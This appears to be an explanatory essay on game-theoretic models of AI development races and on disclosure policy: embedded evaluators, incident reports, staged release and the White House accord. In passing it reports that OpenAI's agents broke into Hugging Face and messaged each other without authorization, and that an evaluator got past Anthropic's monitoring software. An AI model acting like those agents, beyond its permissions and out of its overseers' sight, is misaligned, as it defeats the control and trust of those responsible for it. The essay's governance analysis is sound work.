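Whether openness makes the race safer depends on how much luck matters. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, letting both states see each other's capability makes the race safer if m is below about 6 and more dangerous if m is above that (a lower m means luck matters more). When states can see each other's capability, most of the danger comes from close rivals that cut safety to get ahead. These rivals quickly become more careful as luck matters more, because cutting safety gains them less. When each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states,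 whose choices respond more slowly to changes in m.

Whether developers should want to see each other's progress therefore depends partly on how decisive an AI race is. The current market does not look very decisive, since OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars and customers can switch between them. That could change if the first company to automate AI research got far ahead of the others. Nobody has measured m for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify.

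The race in their model becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster. A state's own precautions then protect it less, because its rival may be careless. If both states contribute equally to the danger and enmity is 0.9, safety falls by up to 45% when neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities. This version fits AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because several developers train and use powerful models at the same time.

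Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own, succeeding less than four months later. In that case, seeing a rival's success sped up the race. But secrecy sped up the race to build long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and pressed for a rapid buildup, and in 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

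The missile race also fits the theory poorly. The United States kept building after learning that it was far ahead, and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. The examples illustrate the model but don't test it, because they were chosen to fit it and differ in much more than how well the rivals could see each other.

Uncertainty about a rival can have lasting effects even when the rival is failing. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would not succeed. But he could say this only because the race turned out to be one-sided. If American officials had learned in 1943 that Germany was a few months behind, they might have worked even faster.

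### When rivals can respond to each other

Companies can change their speed over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at every moment. A company's capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold, which is how much capability safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed, g.

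There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. The companies in this model care only about profit, but they may still slow down because of this risk.

Each company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a rate β. The companies discount future profit at a rate r. We can illustrate the result with made-up values of α = 0.10, β = 0.06, r = 0.08 and g = 0.5, and a hazard of 0.03 per period above the threshold.

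If both companies pace (develop at the speed of the safety threshold), each company's profit grows by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.02 per period, and its future profits are worth 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7 times its current profit. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time, so future profits are worth only 14.3 times current profit. Both companies would therefore prefer pacing together to racing.

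One company could do better still by racing while the other paces. If its rival never noticed, its profit would grow by 0.10 − 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.07 per period and be worth 25 times its current profit, even with the risk of disaster. It holds back because the rival would start racing too once it found out.

### How long a hidden lead can last

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only after a deployment lag of L periods. A company that secretly races therefore has L periods before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it built up in that time.

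With the illustrative numbers and a hazard h, the value of racing secretly is:

B(L) = 1 ÷ (0.01 + h) − [1 ÷ (0.01 + h) − 1 ÷ (0.04 + h)] × e^(−(0.01 + h) × L)

At h = 0.03, this is 25 − 10.7 × e^(−0.04L). If the lag is three periods, racing secretly is worth 15.5, less than the 16.7 from pacing, so neither company is tempted. If the lag is 12 periods, racing secretly is worth 18.4, and an understanding to pace would break down. The two options are worth the same at a lag of 6.3 periods, the longest lag at which pacing can last. Fudenberg and Koh call this L*.

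| Hazard per period | Pacing | Racing, noticed at once | Racing, never noticed | L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 16.7 | 15.4 | 28.6 | 2.9 periods |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 6.3 periods |
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 16.2 periods |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.7 | No limit |

If the hazard is below 0.02, racing is so profitable that the companies would race even if they could see all of each other's progress. If it is 0.05 or above, pacing can last however long the lag is, because secret racing is too dangerous to be worth it. Transparency therefore matters only when the hazard is between these values, or more generally between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

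Faster safety research can replace transparency in this model. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of half, pacing could last at any lag once the hazard reached 0.02. Companies would give up less growth by staying at the threshold, so they would gain less from breaking the understanding.

A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Both companies racing is also a stable outcome at every lag, because each has a reason to race if it expects the other to. In one numerical example without a lag, Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. Two companies that can see each other's progress perfectly may therefore keep racing until each has some reason to believe that the other will slow down too.

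The length of a period is arbitrary, so L* cannot be compared directly with real delays, such as the six weeks or more that Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it. If a period is a year, a limit of 6.3 periods allows a very long delay. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be about seven and a half months.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until deployment is also doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. Unreleased models can help engineers build the next ones, so a secret lead could grow faster than the formula predicts.

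*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delay using a different model, in which companies decide when to stop developing and can never restart. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, there is a limit to how far they push the technology. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, they can go past that limit, which makes ruin more likely. When the danger is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops. *Racing to Ruin* describes the result under delayed information as a war of attrition, in which each company holds out hoping the other will stop first.

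### Giving rivals the findings themselves

A developer could go further and publish everything it learns. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research leaves less time for safety work to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt all three.

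| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The three labs race faster than is good for them as a group, for two reasons. Each counts only a third of the danger its research adds, because the other two bear the rest. Each also hopes to win the prize ahead of the others, although someone will win it at any speed. With the baseline numbers, a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

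Publishing every finding immediately would remove both reasons. No lab could get ahead, because its discoveries would reach the others at once. Each lab's research would also speed up all three labs and add to a danger they share, so each would have to weigh the whole danger against its own gain. In theory, the labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without being ordered to.

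The 18 months and 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusted how much speed affects the prize until racing labs in the model chose to spend half of their computing on capability research. The model therefore estimates how much slower cooperating labs would go if that scenario were right.

The 69-month figure also depends on assumptions about computing. Gan assumes that each lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so even when the research share is cut from 50% to 0.06%, the amount of computing used for research eventually becomes large. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows more research, and Gan's formulas imply a takeoff period of about 48 months.

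If the risk is below about 12%, no prize value makes labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5–10%. Those estimates were not specific to a rapid takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than AI development in general, so the risk in that scenario could still exceed 12%. But someone who thinks even a rapid takeoff carries only a 5% risk should not rely on these results.

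Real publication would also fall short of the ideal, because labs release findings late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage of getting ahead. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Partial openness could be worse than none if it brings competitors closer together while leaving them something to win. Suppose the teams in the two-team example can see each other's capabilities. If A's publications raised B's capability from 0.1 to 0.9, the risk of disaster would rise from 0% to 70%. Bostrom similarly worries that openness shrinks the leader's margin for safety.

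A leader could instead share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain between competing powers in which the one behind agrees not to pursue a risky technology, and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. The bargain doesn't need an outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards for being first are high, whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

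Seeing what happens to a rival's product can also slow releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. A company that waits may still be improving its models, so this result concerns when companies release AI rather than how fast they develop it.

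### Why the models disagree

| Model | What competitors choose | What openness gives them | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety, once | Knowledge of rivals' capabilities | More danger if enmity is high, sometimes less if it is low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety, once | The same, in a race that also involves luck | Less danger unless small leads are decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Earlier knowledge that a rival is racing | Pacing becomes possible at intermediate danger |
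| Gan | A constant share of computing for research | All of the rivals' findings | Labs slow to the pace of a common rule |

Whether competitors can respond to what they see makes the biggest difference. If each team chooses only once, a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts back on safety to protect its lead, because it can't promise restraint or punish the rival for breaking such a promise. When companies choose their speed repeatedly, seeing each other's progress also lets them check that both are keeping to an understanding.

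The same disclosure can reassure rivals or encourage them to race. Suppose an outside evaluator reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are two months apart. If the companies have an understanding to limit their pace, and the gap was also two months in the last report, the news is reassuring. If they have no such understanding, each may learn only that a little more speed could put it ahead. So it matters whether the companies have some agreement or expectation of restraint before they start showing each other their progress.

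The models also define openness differently. In the first three, a company learns how its rival is doing but gains nothing that improves its own AI, while in Gan's it receives the rival's discoveries. An evaluator could tell Google that Anthropic's internal model had passed some level of capability without revealing how to build such a model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag in this way. Their result therefore doesn't support publishing training methods, and Gan's doesn't show that publishing test scores would be enough.

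### Money and public trust in the models

Most of these models leave out fundraising, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes the resources that companies can spend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. More resources for each company always make AGI arrive sooner on average. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The effect of more resources on the risk of catastrophe can then be the reverse of their effect in a smaller market. Cheaper capital would therefore speed up AI in this model, but it would not always make AI more dangerous.

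Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out customers' trust in companies, but its formula shows how that trust could matter. If distrust cut every company's profit by 20%, whether the company paced or raced, both options would be worth 20% less, so the choice between them would not change.

The result is different if people become more distrustful as AI becomes more capable, because each improvement then earns a company less. Suppose this lowers α, the growth in profit from a company's own capability, from 0.10 to 0.08. At a hazard of 0.03, L* rises from 6.3 periods to about 14, because a secret lead is worth less. General hostility to AI companies might therefore have little effect on a race, while reluctance to buy the most powerful systems could make restraint easier to maintain.

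The model behind that conclusion assumes that development costs nothing. But a company that loses a fifth of its revenue may be unable to pay for the chips it needs to race, even if it still wants to.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

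Each Unsafe choice made a player more likely to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

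Players reacted more clearly to each other. In the most detailed analyses, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This fits the idea that competitors match each other's restraint or racing. It also means that letting people see each other's choices can spread carelessness as well as caution.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions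 had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population in which more successful strategies spread. When success strongly influenced which strategies simulated players adopted, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then respond. The version that best matched the real players gave success much less influence and included more random behavior, so the winning strategies are a poor guide to what people did.

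The experiment did not test secrecy, because it did not compare players who could see their opponents with players who could not. Careless players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer might endanger its rivals and everyone else. Shared danger gives competitors a reason to encourage each other's restraint, and the experiment left that reason out.

### From two players to a real industry

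The models assume that competitors know how dangerous their technology is. Real developers disagree about this, and the disagreement alone could prevent pacing. With the illustrative numbers, a company that believes the hazard is 0.01 would race even if it could see everything its rival was doing, while one that believes it is 0.05 would be willing to pace without seeing its rival's internal models. Seeing each other's progress would not settle their disagreement, because they would need evidence about the danger itself.

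Progress is also harder to observe in practice than in the models. Epoch AI's estimate for a single AI model can be uncertain by more than five months of progress, so a rival might miss a modest speedup even if every AI model became public immediately. A false alarm could be just as harmful, because if both companies plan to race after any sign of cheating, a measurement error could end a pause that both had kept.

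A company may also mislead its rivals. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the United States responded by building more missiles. An AI developer might exaggerate its progress to discourage competitors or attract investors, or understate it to avoid a response. Rivals would therefore need a way to check what they were told.

Such checks could also affect Anthropic's promise to delay development, which applies only while the company considers itself the leader. The promise could take effect if reliable information showed that the company was ahead, but it would no longer apply if the company turned out to be slightly behind.

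Finally, each company in the models is a single player that knows everything about its own work. But OpenAI's leaders did not know about their agents' unauthorized messages before the Hugging Face break-in, so a rival told everything those leaders knew would not have learned about the messages either.

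## What do these effects imply for the design of governance?

An outsider with access to OpenAI's logs might have found the messages between agents that the company's leaders missed. The designers of a disclosure rule have to decide who that outsider should be, what they should see, how soon, and what they can do about what they find.

### Who receives the information: everyone or a few auditors

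The most open proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI development and that each needs to check that the other is complying. The group compares four options and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under the first three.

| Option | Who can examine the research | What stays protected | Progress that leaks |
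|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Model weights and much of the training data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors; the public gets redacted reports | Most research, inside secure data centers | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors who stay on site with the researchers | Everything except the weights of models sent out for use | 14% |
| Shutdown | Inspectors who check how companies use their computers | No large-scale research remains | – |

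The group prefers total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly all their code, experiments and methods as they worked, and anyone could rent computing power to experiment on unreleased models. To protect the weights, the research data centers would send out only about one megabyte of data per second. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days, and a public record of everything sent out would give others a chance to notice the theft.

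The main argument for publishing safety evidence is that it would improve regulation. Officials have to judge safety cases, which are developers' written arguments that a system is safe enough. If the evidence is secret, the only experts who know it well work for the company the officials regulate. Publishing it would let academics and competitors look for mistakes.

Publication would also give companies less reason to race for secret algorithms, as in Gan's model of labs that share every finding, though no AI industry has tried this. For example, if competitors could immediately copy the design, a company would gain little from building an AI system that is harder to monitor because people cannot read its reasoning.

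The main objection is that leaked algorithms would help covert projects and foreign rivals that ignore the agreement. Suppose new algorithms make law-abiding developers ten times as efficient, and a covert project improves only through leaks. If the group's guesses about leaks apply to progress measured in multiples, the covert project would become about 4.7 times as efficient under total transparency, 3 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. The group calls its guesses very rough and says its members are not security experts.

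It proposes that governments try to limit the damage by slowing the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. It also treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Someone who expects governments to regulate well, or to miss large hidden data centers, could reasonably choose one of the more secretive options.

The evidence that published methods help followers is stronger than the evidence that publication stops a race. The case for total transparency therefore depends heavily on the agreement between the American and Chinese governments. If one American company published its research today, China would receive it without having promised anything in return.

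### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators offer a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure, because a few outsiders see confidential material and report their conclusions to the public. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Earlier outside testing was narrower. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of models before their release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge by questioning a model.

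By December, both companies had agreed terms with evaluators:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 15 | November 16 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed models, safety claims and time periods |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI selects the employees |
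| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because it is unfavorable |

METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team finds.

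Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risk, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators in addition to Apollo. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on November 13, describes a six-week pilot, so that work could not have finished before late December. Apollo's four-month assessment will run until at least March 2027.

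Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but says that they fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

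Rules about what employees can discuss with evaluators matter because employees can tell evaluators where to look. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, but employees who believe it may tell evaluators less.

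Independence is a separate problem, because the companies choose their own examiners. Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is less independent than METR, which works unpaid. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they examine.

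Even a fully independent team could miss a great deal. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, another security specialist quoted there, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for. Both can be right, since a small team may find serious problems but be unable to rule out others.

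### What the information contains

Evaluators can report a danger without publishing the methods that would help a competitor. When METR's researcher got past Anthropic's monitoring software, for example, the public could learn that the software had a weakness without learning how Anthropic trains Claude. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive.

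But readers cannot check a conclusion if the developer has removed the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave readers reason to wonder what the report left out. The newer agreements let METR and Apollo explain how redactions limit their findings, even when they cannot reveal what was removed.

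Investors need different information, such as what an AI failure could cost the company. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that listed companies report important AI incidents on Form 8-K, which American companies use to announce major events within four business days. These incidents would include widespread model failures, major outages and the loss of a model bought from another company. The paper also proposes a new section of the annual report on AI strategy, risks and oversight.

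Strauss and colleagues modeled the proposal on the SEC's 2023 cyberattack rule, which they think made companies report attacks faster and spend more on preventing them. They also found a gap in current reporting, since companies wrote almost entirely about business matters, such as partnerships and financial results, across 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings between November 2022 and September 2025.

The proposal relies on investors to reward careful companies with cheaper capital, but the evidence that they do so is weak, especially for the largest developers. The rule would also cover only incidents that matter to investors. Courts weigh the probability of an event against its size, so a 1% chance of losing $50 billion counts roughly like a certain loss of $500 million. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is 0.03% of its value, so the company might decide it need not report the danger.

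These duties would not apply to private companies. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse a 2012 law that raised from 500 to 2,000 the number of shareholders a company can have before it must report publicly. An investment fund set up to hold a company's shares counts as one shareholder, however many people invest in it. Anthropic's stock market listing has since brought it under the reporting rules, but OpenAI remains private.

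### How soon the information arrives

Incident reports help other developers most when they arrive before those developers make the same mistake. In the clearest case so far, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to look for intrusions by its own models, and Anthropic reported three within nine days. Google's similar incident in May became public only in September, too late to warn other developers before the summer.

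The public does not always need to hear about a weakness first, because a detailed report could help attackers exploit it before it is repaired. A regulator could warn other developers within days and publish the details after the repair. A fixed deadline would prevent the company from delaying publication indefinitely. California and New York already require prompt incident reports, but only to officials.

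A developer can also release a dangerous model in stages. Landolt and colleagues examine this in *The Oracle's Gambit* by modeling a contest between people who repair software and people who attack it. Defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and distribute a repair, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or learn about it by studying the repair, and write a program that exploits it.

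Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, so a step with a 25% chance takes four weeks on average. With the model's numbers for Claude Mythos Preview, attackers need about seven weeks to prepare and defenders need about ten to send out a repair. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, they need almost 12 weeks, and the defenders finish first. These times don't account for the possibility that attackers study the repair.

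Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the developer should have given defenders exclusive access to Mythos Preview for 24 weeks. The frequency of attacks would then be 0.27, compared with 0.34 if everyone got the model at once. With one software flaw to repair instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks.

The number of days is much less reliable than the general argument for a head start. Five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated the chances of success, and the researchers set the harm from delay within a range where a limited head start would be best. When the researchers varied the estimates, some head start was still best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview.

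Other developers could also end the advantage early. According to the British estimate described earlier, open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyberattack ability by about four to seven months. The 168-day period is about five and a half months, so attackers might have an equally capable model from another developer by the time it ends.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in stages. With early access, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic gave access to another 150 organizations (Fortune, 2026). A larger group can protect more software, but it also gives attackers more ways to gain access.

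The government could also get early access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asks companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month could help officials prepare for new cyberattacks. It may delay a release, but the company can keep training its next model.

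### What the recipient can do with it

Embedded evaluators can publish a warning, but they cannot stop a training run. A regulator can fine a company if the law allows it, and a court can order a company to produce documents. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit might reveal evidence OpenAI would not let an evaluator publish.

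The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives nobody the power to stop a project. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. Each also promised to hire or work with an independent auditor and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

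Gan argues that an agreement like this will not slow a race. In his model, H is the total danger accumulated during the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces H by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under a common rule. An audit does not change a lab's reward for finishing early, so the gap between these thresholds remains.

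Audits could still make the race less dangerous if they led companies to do more safety work:

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race and spend 5% on safety | 50% | 75% |
| All three must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
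| A common rule without that limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The extra safety spending lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, even though the labs respond by racing harder. Gan's formula implies that the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 16. Spending five times as much on safety would therefore reduce the risk almost as much as a one-year delay, so someone who thinks a speed limit is politically impossible could reasonably support audits.

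The accord does not require companies to spend 25%, or any other share, of their computing on safety, and Gan does not measure how well audits work. His model also leaves out an indirect way for audits to slow development. An auditor may find a problem managers did not know about, and they may stop work to fix it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and an outside auditor's concerns could sometimes have the same effect.

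A binding limit on the pace of AI development would have a better chance of slowing the whole industry, but somebody would have to enforce it. Competitors that privately agreed to slow down could face antitrust lawsuits, since such agreements can harm customers. A law could set the limit for everyone and give inspectors access to records of how companies use their computers.

### Objections to disclosure rules

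Some disclosure makes a company look open without telling anyone much. In their 2024 annual reports, 56% of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk, but Strauss and colleagues say that many such warnings are standard phrases. One remedy is to require specific claims that an outsider can test, rather than promises to take safety seriously. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach. One claim Apollo will test at OpenAI is that models have not tried to undermine the company's controls during internal use.

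Disclosure rules may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose one company checks 1,000 training runs and reports ten failures, while another checks 100 and reports two. The first looks worse, although its failure rate is half as high. If Anthropic had not searched its test records, it would have had no intrusions to disclose. The AI Futures Project admits that total transparency might discourage research that could have embarrassing results.

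A rule can reduce this problem by requiring companies to report how many tests they ran as well as how many failed. It can also set a minimum amount of testing, or require outsiders to do some of it. Lower penalties for problems that a company finds and reports itself would help too, as long as companies still expected to lose more by hiding a problem than by reporting it.

Another objection is that paperwork favors large companies. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That would be 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $100 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have exempted smaller developers, with suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to Metaverse Post's *Anthropic Unveils AI Transparency Framework Focused On Public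 Safety* (2025).

Exempting small companies from disclosure rules protects them, but it can also exempt one with a dangerous model. A threshold based on tested capabilities would cover that company, though someone would first have to pay for the tests. Not every kind of disclosure would put small companies at a disadvantage. If all companies had to publish their methods, small developers might gain more than large ones because they would have more to learn.

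### Earning trust and deserving it

A company can gain trust it doesn't deserve if people believe its promises and never check them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protection by the time a model needed the third. Claude 4 Opus needed the third level in May 2025, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully met this commitment. Anthropic said that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current one defined which capabilities would require the fourth level. Anthropic's main list of changes did not mention the removal of the original promise, although a linked document did.

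A company that reports its failures may be trusted less than one that keeps quiet about them. A rule that aims only to make people trust AI could therefore reward companies for hiding their failures.

Reports help people trust the right developers only if careless developers find it hard to get reassuring ones. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If companies write their own reports, perhaps 95% of careful developers and 90% of careless ones will publish a reassuring report. A developer with such a report would then have a 51% chance of being careful, barely above the 50% for developers overall. If independent evaluators instead gave reassuring reports to 95% of careful developers but only 30% of careless ones, the chance would be 76%.

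These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters that evaluators are free to publish unfavorable reports. If they aren't, readers have little reason to believe their favorable ones.

### Designs for faster, slower or safer development

People who want faster AI development have reasons to support some oversight. Evaluators and quick incident warnings could prevent a disaster that might lead to strict laws, and neither requires a general slowdown. NDTV reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Publishing research methods without limiting the pace of development might also help, though it would probably help followers more than the leading companies. Mandatory waiting periods would slow development.

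Those who want slower development should not rely on disclosure alone. A binding limit on research, enforced by inspectors, would address speed directly. If such a law cannot be passed, companies might still agree to slow down together, but they would need to know quickly if one of them sped up. Today's evaluators do not clearly provide that information. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its confidentiality rules prevent it from freely telling one how far the other has advanced. The companies would have to agree on a few measures of progress that evaluators could share.

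If the main goal is safer development, at whatever speed, the evidence best supports having developers warn one another quickly and letting evaluators examine internal systems and speak freely with staff. Staged release can also reduce harm from models that are good at cyberattacks, but competitors may not see what a withheld model can do, which is a drawback for anyone who also wants companies to slow down together. A developer can avoid much of this problem by announcing the model's abilities while limiting who can use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.
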